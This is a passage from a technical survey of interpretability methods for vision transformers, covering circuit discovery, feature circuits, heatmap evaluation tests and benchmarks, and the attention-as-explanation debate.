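| ViT-L/32 | +0.16% | −1.41% | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80% | −15.67% | −26.50% | +7.28% |

Twelve neurons are 0.03% of those in ViT-B/16, so a 2.4% fall is large for such a small change. The gain from doubling is less surprising, because the search uses the correct label to find neurons that raise that label's probability.

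These tests show that the twelve neurons together affect the prediction, but not that they form a path. The tests would give the same result if each neuron affected the prediction through the skip connections without influencing the next neuron in the chain. Showing a path would require changing the activation of, for example, the neuron in layer 4 and checking whether the activation of the one in layer 5 changes too.

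### Connections between heads and MLPs

Żukowska and colleagues draw their graph of attention heads and MLPs using Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), which tests connections directly. A connection from component $u$ to component $v$ represents the part of $v$'s input that $u$ added to the residual stream. A head may feed several later MLPs, and only one of those connections may matter.

For each class, the search uses 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. Each has a counterpart in which image-editing software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. The search then works as follows:

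1. Run the photographs and their counterparts through the model, and store what every head and MLP adds to the residual stream.
2. Choose one connection and replace what it carries with the value from the counterpart.
3. If the logit of the correct class barely changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the connection.
4. Move to the next connection, keeping all earlier replacements.

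This is activation patching applied to single connections. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds for photograph $x$, and $\tilde x$ is the counterpart, component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the rest.

To save time, Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a layer one shared input, which reduces the number of connections in ViT-B from about 11,600 to about 2,000. As a result, a circuit can show that a head in layer 2 feeds the attention step of layer 5, but not which of that step's 12 heads uses the information.

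In ViT-B, the circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections, or roughly 200. Two faster methods from work on language models performed worse than Vi-CD. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient instead of carrying it out, did little better than removing connections at random. EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several intermediate points, did better but needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD for similar accuracy. The pattern was the same in OpenCLIP. Vi-CD takes more computation because it has to test every connection at least once.

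Similar classes also have similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. The revolver circuit most resembled those for rifles.

Two design choices limit what these circuits explain. The counterpart image keeps the original background, so a connection that carries only background information has nearly the same value in both runs, and the search discards it. Vi-CD can therefore find how a model processes the zebra but not whether it relies on the savannah. The accuracy figures also come only from images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "zebra" would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and testing whether the merged circuit can distinguish the two classes.

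### Scoring heads by their use of the background

The background is the main concern of Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *CIGMA*. Their method scores attention heads one at a time. For each correctly classified image, it hides the background and measures how far the model's class probabilities move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. It then repeats the measurement with head $h$ set to zero. If $B_i$ is the shift for image $i$ in the full model and $B_i^{(-h)}$ is the shift without the head, the score over $N$ images is

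$$\mathrm{CIGMA}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(B_i - B_i^{(-h)}\right)$$

If hiding the background shifts the prediction by 0.10 in the full model and by 0.06 without the head, the head scores 0.04.

The experiments used three large models that combine images and text, not ordinary ViT classifiers. According to *CIGMA*, removing the 16 highest-scoring heads raised accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and reduced reliance on the background by 79.5% to 88.1%.

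The second figure is weaker evidence because of how the method defines "background". The method searches for a small region that preserves the model's original prediction, keeps the top 35% of pixels, and counts the rest as background, without using outlines of the object. If a model recognises a waterbird by the water, the search may well include the water in the "foreground", and the score would then miss the shortcut it should find. A separate test on Waterbirds avoids this problem by measuring accuracy directly. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 68.9% to 86.2%.

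The heads also seem to depend on one another. Maliha and Hougen summarise background reliance as a ratio from 0 to 1, which was near 0.07 after all 16 heads were removed. Given the reported reductions, it must have started at roughly 0.34 or higher, so it fell by at least about 0.27. Removing only the early, middle or late heads lowered it by 0.015, 0.035 and 0.018 respectively, a total of 0.068. Each of these partial removals also reduced accuracy slightly, whereas removing all 16 raised it. If the figures share the same starting point, scores for single heads are a poor guide to what a group of heads does. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of dependence in language models, where a head's role varied with the other heads present.

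### Paths between features

A neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things, which makes a path through it hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to separate these responses. They rewrite a token $x$ as a combination of features from a large dictionary, of which only a few may be active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

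TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. They labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 outside participants found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer, though less so in the middle layers. Some early features depended on how the model divides the image into patches. One responded to an L-shaped corner only if the corner lay within a single patch.

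Their residual replacement model links features in neighbouring layers. It estimates how much an earlier feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through a later feature $d$:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0)$$

Here $u_0$ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. Suppose $u$ is 4 above its median, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the class score by 0.3. The link's importance is then $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The search picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features one layer earlier with the strongest links to those, and continues back to the first layer.

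In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, layers 0 to 5 contained mainly "green" features (Kim and colleagues count layers from 0). Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and features for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature for Granny Smith apples combined colour and shape.

Kim and colleagues measured how much of the class score remained when they set every feature outside the circuit to its median. The table gives the average over circuits of different sizes, where 100% means the circuit fully preserves the score.

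| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In the ViT, selecting features by their links rather than by their total effect raised the result from 64.9% to 74.2%, and correcting noisy gradients raised it to 94.1%.

These circuits are simple because they leave a lot out. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens, so the circuit shows that "green" led to "Granny Smith" but not where the green was in the photograph. The circuits also omit the attention steps and MLPs, whose effects appear only indirectly in the gradients. Token paths and feature paths therefore give different information, and neither traces a full route from an image patch through named components to the class.

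Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, link features using interventions instead of gradients. Their toolbox, ViSAE, sets one feature to zero, reconstructs the layer's tokens without it, runs the next layer and records which features there become weaker. The neuron chains lack this direct check. The circuit for a school bus began with colours such as yellow and green, continued with features such as "vehicle" and "lights", and ended with "bus" and "school". The feature names come from a set of 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts. They describe what a feature resembles, so a feature called "school" may respond to something narrower.

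Editing the features changed the model's predictions. The model classified one image of a waterbird on a land background as a landbird with 54% confidence. Setting the "tree" and "rock" features to zero changed the prediction to waterbird with 89% confidence, while strengthening them raised the confidence in landbird to 94%. Across the Waterbirds dataset, *Inside the Visual Mind* reports a 48.2% improvement in accuracy for the worst-performing group.

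### Which layers the paths pass through

The methods largely agree on the order in which features appear. Kim and colleagues found colours and lines in early layers and objects in late ones. Dorszewski and colleagues found the same order in neurons, and ViSAE's school bus circuit also follows it. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found colours and simple textures first, then objects, then whole scenes across the layers of a 24-layer CLIP model.

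The methods give different results for which layers matter most, and some can't be used to compare layers. The neuron method selects exactly one neuron per layer, and the residual replacement model selects the same number of features in each layer, so the search forces both kinds of path to pass through every layer.

When a method doesn't fix the layers in advance, the results depend on the model. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* first ranked neurons individually and counted the influential ones in each layer. The distributions for ViT-B/16 and MAE-B/16 were almost the reverse of each other, although the two models have nearly identical architectures.

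Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also found differences between models. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs. A feature can contribute to the MLP output in its own layer and in every later one:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Links can therefore skip layers. CLIP's links were densest in deep layers, DINO's were strongest between shallow and middle layers, and the supervised ViT's were mostly between neighbouring layers. The method mainly captures MLPs, so it may miss links that attention creates.

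*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for OpenCLIP, a CLIP model. When the model recognised abstract concepts in icons, the flow through its circuits was concentrated in early to middle layers. Blocking the paths with the most flow lowered the model's confidence. The two studies used different images and measures of flow, so a claim such as "CLIP decides in its deep layers" depends as much on the method as on the model. The conflict might disappear if someone applied both methods to the same model and photographs.

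In *CIGMA*, Maliha and Hougen removed four attention heads from layers 1 to 4, eight from layers 5 to 12 and four from later layers. They report that the removed heads were concentrated in the middle layers, but the middle group has twice as many layers as the early one, so both lost an average of one head per layer.

### Circuits that work without being the mechanism

The main objection to this research is that a search for a small, accurate subnetwork can find one that the model doesn't use. Masking can find subnetworks that perform well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. Those networks have no learned mechanism to discover, so the accuracy comes from choosing which parts to keep rather than from training.

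Pruning experiments on small language models show the same danger. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten. In some circuits for real tasks, pruning also changed what a node responded to.

This can happen when connections cancel each other. Suppose three connections contribute to the zebra logit's lead over the horse logit. The first adds 6, the second always cancels it by subtracting 6, and the third adds 1. The full model therefore predicts zebra by a margin of 1. A circuit with only the first connection also predicts zebra, by a margin of 6. Removing the first from the full model reverses the answer, because the second still subtracts 6 and the margin falls to −5. The first connection thus appears both sufficient and necessary,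 although it and the second have no net effect. Removing both at once would reveal this, because the margin would stay at 1. A good check therefore removes many combinations of components.

Vi-CD and the residual replacement model both use "faithfulness" to mean how well a circuit preserves the model's output. This is a weaker standard than matching what the model relies on. Kim and colleagues also cap their scores at 100%, so a circuit that overshoots the full model's class score, as in the example, would still score 100%.

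One reply is that these searches choose from far fewer parts than masks over individual weights do. Vi-CD chooses among about 2,000 connections, while ViT-B has some 86 million weights. That makes an accidental success less likely, but the nonsense task shows that a few dozen nodes can be enough for one.

Researchers often compare selected circuits with random ones, and the selected circuits score clearly higher. But only the selected circuits were chosen for their performance, so the comparison can't show whether the search found a real mechanism or just a circuit that scores well. Random circuits also score high on some measures. Kim and colleagues removed each circuit from the full model and measured how much of the class score disappeared. Their feature circuits scored at least 99.6%, but random ones scored 78.1% in the ViT and 90.1% in DINOv2.

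Repeated searches find somewhat different circuits, and the reason is unclear. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class with different photographs. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. The results were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 connections have about 165 in common. Connections from attention heads were the least stable, and using more photographs made the circuits more alike. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to redundancy, meaning that the model has several overlapping ways to recognise a class. Similarly, Nam and colleagues found several circuits in language models that were each enough for a task. But the results would also vary between runs if the search merely found combinations that work.

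Better evidence comes from using the circuit to predict what an intervention will do to the full model. Żukowska and colleagues did this with text attacks, in which a word written on a photograph makes CLIP name the wrong object. They found circuits that carried the effect of the text and weakened the text's influence on the components in those circuits. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Because they had set the intervention's strength to cut success by about 90%, this drop is less informative than the small loss of accuracy on clean images, from 57.0% to 55.8%. The same intervention was much less effective on random connections. On connections outside the circuit, it barely reduced the attack's success until the model's performance collapsed. Intervening on early layers alone was often enough, which suggests that the text's influence follows identifiable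 routes from early on.

The evidence for ordinary class circuits is weaker. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for weapons to stop CLIP from matching harmless photographs with captions that contained inserted danger words. The error rate fell from 11.68% to between 4.86% and 5.69%, but the same intervention on random connections lowered it to about 9%. About two fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

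Feature circuits have passed similar tests. In the circuit for "freight car", Kim and colleagues found a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. For each of seven classes, they used a single photograph to find one such misleading feature, then removed it. The model's average score for distinguishing photographs of the object from photographs of the misleading cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The effect carried over to new photographs, so it is unlikely to be explained by a coincidence in the original ones.

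Chen and colleagues removed the ten upstream features with the strongest links for each of 50 classes. Accuracy in CLIP fell from 60% to 22%, while removing random features left it at 66%. The gap was smaller in DINO, where accuracy was 62% after removing the selected features and 73% after removing random ones. These results show that the selected features matter, but not that every link drawn between them is real. Kim and colleagues tested the links by ablating features and measuring how much the later features in the circuit weakened. In the ViT, they weakened by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The links are better than chance, but a substantial part of the effect would appear between almost any features.

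The most direct way to test the objection would be to run the same search on a ViT with random weights, or with deliberately wrong target classes, and compare the sizes of the circuits at equal accuracy. Żukowska and colleagues report no such test. If 200 connections were also enough in these controls, Vi-CD's small circuits would be little evidence of what training had built. The objection would be much weaker if the search needed most of the network or failed altogether.

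## How heatmaps are tested and how they score

A heatmap can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model, such as tracing the most obvious object in the photograph. Researchers therefore score heatmaps with several kinds of test. Some change the photograph and record the prediction, some compare the map with the object's position, and others check whether the map changes when the photograph or the model does. The tests often give conflicting results. In a large benchmark from August 2026, attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 but located objects barely better than random points.

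### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two most common tests of whether a map matches what the model relies on. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels or image patches from the highest value on the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones in the photograph with a constant colour.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the predicted class.
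4. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good map should give a small deletion area and a large insertion area. If $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$ of $n$, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

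Suppose a photograph has four patches, which are removed one at a time in the order a heatmap ranks them. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the patches disappear, the map's deletion area is 0.29. If another map's ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, its area is 0.56. The first map is better on this test because its area is smaller.

The deletion and insertion tests measure different things. If a zebra's head and flank are each enough for the model to recognise it, deleting the head first hardly changes the probability, but inserting the head first raises it at once. Both tests use only the order in which the heatmap ranks the patches. Two maps that rank the patches identically get the same score, even if one gives the top patch twice the value of the next and the other gives it a hundred times the value. A good score therefore doesn't show that the values measure how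 much each patch contributes.

These tests have the advantage of not assuming that the model relies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road would rightly score well on deletion, because the model is using the road.

### Unusual images and the methods they favour

A photograph with black squares resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence for the class was removed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect. When random patches were blacked out, the convolutional network ResNet-50 often predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its wrong answers had little to do with the original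 class.

This can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, which repeatedly blanks out regions and scores each by its effect on the prediction. They removed the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: the model's own, one from the same architecture with a different random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate.

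ViTs allow a cleaner test, because one can drop a patch's token instead of painting over its pixels. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT, the prediction changed fastest when they dropped tokens in the order given by the ViT's own map, and following the random map had little effect. Missing tokens are also unusual input for a ViT, but this seems to matter little. Retraining the ViT with half of the patches missing hardly changed its behaviour, whereas similar retraining helped ResNet-50 considerably. Kang and colleagues dropped tokens for the same reason in their study of watermarks and other misleading cues. Many deletion tests on ViTs still replace pixels.

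The choice of replacement can favour some methods over others:

- Painting black over an object that is already black changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks a black object first can score badly.
- Scattered holes may confuse a model more than one compact hole of the same size. A map with scattered peaks can then get a good deletion score without finding anything the model relies on.
- In the insertion test, a compact region can create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background may look like a balloon, which is why they start from a blurred photograph.
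- Some methods build their maps from the same kind of change that the test makes. RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside the tests, darkens random regions and averages the masks, weighted by the class probability. On ResNet-50 it had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

A mathematical result makes the last point more precise. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a related measure that does use the map's values. For a map $\Phi$, a model output $f$ and random changes $I$ to the input $x$, infidelity is

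$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

One test compares the change in output that a heatmap predicts when the input is altered with the change that occurs. Yeh and colleagues proved that the best possible map depends on which alterations are tested. It is the gradient for very small changes to single pixels, and the map obtained by removing each pixel in turn when single pixels are set to zero. Every choice of alterations therefore favors some methods, and a method's rank partly reflects how closely its maps resemble the best map for that choice.

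### Pointing at the object

Other tests compare the map with the object's position in the photograph. In the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced, a map scores a hit if its single brightest point lies on an object of the chosen class. The score is

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

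which Zhang and colleagues averaged over classes.

The pointing game is easy when objects are large and central. On VOC07, a standard collection of photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% for one of the networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a harder subset, in which the objects of the chosen class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on this subset.

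The pointing game ignores everything except the brightest point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed measuring the share of the map's total "energy" that falls on the object instead. If $h_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, with no negative values, and $M$ is the object's area, the share is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} h_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

$M$ is the box around the object. An exact outline gives a stricter test, because a box usually includes some background. A completely even map scores the fraction of the image that $M$ covers, so readers need that fraction to interpret the result.

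Both tests measure whether a map highlights the object, not whether the model used the object to classify the image. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph in which the map for "sink" highlights the tap, and they count this as a failure because sinks and taps often appear together. But if the classifier does recognise sinks by their taps, the test penalises a correct map. The opposite error is more dangerous for someone checking a model. A map that always outlines the bird would get a perfect score even if the model classified waterbirds by the water.

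### Stability under small changes

Two nearly identical photographs should usually have similar maps. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert$$

In practice, researchers try a few random changes and keep the largest difference, which can miss the true maximum. Lower values mean a more stable map.

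Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that never changes, whatever the photograph, gets the best possible stability score, so stability means little on its own. A sharp change can also be correct, for example when a small alteration to the photograph changes which evidence the model uses.

However, making a heatmap more stable doesn't have to make it less accurate. Yeh and colleagues averaged maps over slightly altered copies of the input and found that this often improved both sensitivity and infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, instead describes a trade-off between showing how the model behaves at one exact input and showing its average behaviour around that input. Smoothing favours the second.

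### Randomising the model

A map that explains a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the classifier back to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a second version, they randomised a single layer each time and left the others intact.

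Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same throughout. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. A person who saw a sharp outline of a bird in such a map might well take it for an explanation.

For some methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. But the signs had changed, and the correlation between signed values dropped to about zero almost immediately.

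Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that looks the same for such a network and a properly trained one can't explain the relation between images and labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when applied to the network trained on shuffled labels.

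Later work disputes how much failing a sanity check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. In its modified test, each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, so a trained model had a reason to ignore the others. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the random weights are drawn. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a ViT variant called HiT and found that its maps changed greatly after randomisation, though the maps from before and after were more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

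Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence, because a map of meaningless noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights. The test is most useful for finding parts of the model that a method does not use. Attention rollout uses only attention weights, so randomising the classifier leaves its map unchanged even though the predicted class becomes arbitrary. Randomising earlier layers does change the map, because it changes the attention weights.

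### The August 2026 benchmark

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight models: ResNet-50, the standard ViT-B/16 and six later transformer designs. Every test used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, all with exact object outlines, and each map explained the class the model had predicted. The table gives some of the results for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Pointing game (box) | Energy on the object (outline) | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
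|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.090 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.926 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.176 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.692 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.699 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.186 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.677 |

Rollout scored 0.64 on the pointing game, only slightly better than random points, which scored about 0.61. With 1,000 photographs, the gap is about two standard errors. Rollout's stability is less impressive than it looks, because its maps are nearly flat and a flat map can't change much. RISE, the second most stable method, had even flatter maps.

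The sensitivity figures should also be read with caution. Nishankar and colleagues tried only three random changes per photograph, and a few extreme cases dominate some averages. When they repeated the test for Grad-CAM++ on 100 photographs, the average was 18.1 but the median was 2.0, and the score for one photograph was 523. Grad-CAM's average fell from 1.94 to 0.27 with a different implementation, so even a large difference between two methods may come partly from differences in software.

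#### How the box saturates

The pointing game scores were high because the target was large. Nishankar and colleagues drew one box around each photograph's object outline, and these boxes covered 59% of the image on average, while the objects covered only 18%. A random point therefore lands in the box more than half the time, and almost any compact map with its peak near the centre gets a nearly perfect score. The test can't distinguish between methods that all score near 1.00.

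Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, three of the later designs, but the share of its energy inside the object's outline was only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. The benchmark tested six methods on energy, not including rollout, and none exceeded 0.60 on any model. The methods also ranked differently on energy, where VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the photograph, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

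Izadi and colleagues' paper on CAAP, the heatmap method that uses activation patching, shows how much scores depend on the target. They counted a hit only if the brightest point lay within the object's outline. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 45.3% and rollout 14.8%. The photographs differ from those in the benchmark, but if objects covered about 18% of the image, as they do there, rollout did no better than chance.

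The energy score also has weaknesses. Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map, so evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it. They then rescaled each map from 0 to 1, which distorts the patches' shares. For example, four patches with values of 5, 4, 4 and 4 become 1, 0, 0 and 0, which raises the first patch's share from 29% to 100%. A score below 1 also doesn't necessarily mean the heatmap is wrong, since the model may really use the background.

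#### Rankings that do not carry over

A method that works well on one model may do badly on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each model and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between models, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Grad-CAM's pointing game score, for example, fell from 0.98 to 0.55.

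These rankings come from the pointing game with boxes, so saturation probably explains some of the disagreement, because when many methods score about the same, small chance differences determine their order. Saturation can't explain the large drops, and Grad-CAM's energy on EfficientViT-B2 was also low, at 0.27. The models differ in size as well as design, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark doesn't show that architecture alone causes the differences. It also includes only one standard ViT, so its results for rollout and AttnLRP come from a single model.

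#### A faithfulness test that measured mostly noise

For its main test of faithfulness, the benchmark removed random sets of 224 pixels and correlated each set's total heatmap value with the change in the model's output. It did not use full deletion and insertion curves. The average correlations for all methods and models were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent difference between methods.

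The set-up makes this result unsurprising. Each set contained less than half a percent of the pixels, so removing it would rarely change the output much. Each photograph also had only 20 sets. A correlation between 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, close to the typical variation of 0.234 between photographs in the benchmark. Taking absolute values may have weakened the test further by removing the signs that it relies on. The result therefore doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration.

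A second test, which removed pixels in steps of 448, gave larger differences between methods. On ViT-B/16, RISE and occlusion ranked highest and rollout ranked lowest. Like the test, RISE and occlusion blank out parts of the image; occlusion does this by sliding a blank square over it. Across all eight models, the differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

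### The CAAP comparison

Izadi and colleagues did use deletion and insertion curves, on 500 images per dataset. They subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a higher score is better. The table shows part of their comparison on ViT-L/16, in percentage points. The pointing game again uses the object's outline.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
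|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 67.69 | 56.11 | −11.58 | 14.84 |
| MDA | 57.02 | 62.12 | 5.10 | 14.17 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 53.99 | 68.75 | 14.77 | 20.31 |
| RISE | 55.53 | 71.83 | 16.30 | 40.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.99 | 70.40 | 21.40 | 50.00 |
| ViT-CX | 48.57 | 71.36 | 22.79 | 53.12 |
| CAAP | 42.67 | 73.42 | 30.75 | 73.44 |

Rollout's negative score suggests that its ranking was worse than a random one. With a random order, both tests leave the same number of original patches visible at corresponding points. Insertion fills the rest with a blurred copy of the photograph, and deletion fills it with a constant colour. The blur usually preserves more information, so a random order should score around zero or higher. The comparison didn't include a random ranking to confirm this. Rollout did better on other models, scoring 4.82 on CLIP-L and 10.86 on DINOv2-L.

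CAAP had the best score on most models, but not everywhere:

| Test | CAAP | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-L, insertion | 64.84 | 69.49 (Libra IxG+) |
| DeiT3-L, insertion minus deletion | 33.28 | 35.77 (Libra IxG+) |
| ImageNet-Hard, insertion minus deletion | 20.33 | 23.13 (RISE) |
| DINOv2-L, pointing game | 41.41 | 45.31 (ViT-CX) |

Libra IxG+ is a gradient method that corrects how gradients pass through a transformer's non-linear steps. The researchers tested ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of especially difficult photographs.

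Izadi and colleagues designed CAAP and also chose the competing methods, photographs and settings. They chose CAAP's cut-off layer and neighbourhood size partly by how these settings affected these same scores, and they tested the settings on the same photographs they used for the comparison. This gives CAAP an advantage over methods with fixed settings. The advantage from choosing the cut-off is probably small, because the cut-off had little effect on the insertion results.

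MDA's low score is another reason for caution. MDA adjusts its maps specifically to do well on insertion and deletion, yet it scored far below Grad-CAM on ViT-L/16, so small differences in how researchers run the tests or the methods may have large effects. The pointing game results are also less precise than the others. Their percentages and error margins are consistent with a sample of 128 photographs, so CAAP's four-point deficit on DINOv2-L is well within the uncertainty.

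On ViT-L/16, much of CAAP's score comes from copying internal tokens, not just from placing parts of a photograph in a blank scene, much as the tests do. As a control, Izadi and colleagues pasted the pixels of each 3 by 3 region into a blank image, without copying any internal values, and used the resulting class score for the map. This gave an insertion area of 69.51 and a deletion area of 55.63, a difference of 13.88, compared with 30.75 for CAAP.

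On DeiT3-L, the gain was much smaller. The control's two areas were 64.50 and 33.33, a difference of 31.17, close to CAAP's 33.28. The paper lists this difference as 22.16, and its other differences for this control are also lower than the published areas imply. If the areas are correct, the pixels alone were enough to get most of CAAP's score on DeiT3-L.

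## When a heatmap supports a causal claim

A heatmap can score well on every test in the previous section without justifying a statement such as "layer 8 made the model predict zebra", which is too vague to test. A testable causal claim about a layer or path specifies a change to a particular part of the model, a comparison image that supplies the replacement values, and an outcome to measure, such as a logit. It also states whether the part is necessary or sufficient for that outcome.

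Suppose we have a photograph of a zebra and an edited copy in which the coat is plain brown. One necessity claim is that replacing the coat's tokens after layer 6 with those from the edited copy lowers the zebra logit by 3. The matching sufficiency claim is that copying the original coat tokens into the run on the edited copy raises the logit by 3. Both experiments use the same token positions and the same two images, but they need not change the logit by the same amount.

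Many tests cover only one of the two. *OCCAM* (2026) tests necessity. It removes the region of a photograph that shows a concept, fills the gap by inpainting, and measures how much the logit of the predicted class falls. It also checks that the inpainting itself doesn't cause the fall. It found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for a competing method.

### Attention as explanation

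The best-known dispute about reading causes from a heatmap concerns text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which an LSTM, an older kind of network, reads a text word by word and a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the results. The attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights in trained models with very different ones and got nearly the same predictions. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same answer, the original set can't be a faithful explanation of it.

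In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the first finding but dispute the conclusion drawn from the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the layers that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false, since attention may provide one of several possible explanations. And alternatives are easy to find when a model reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, positive or negative.

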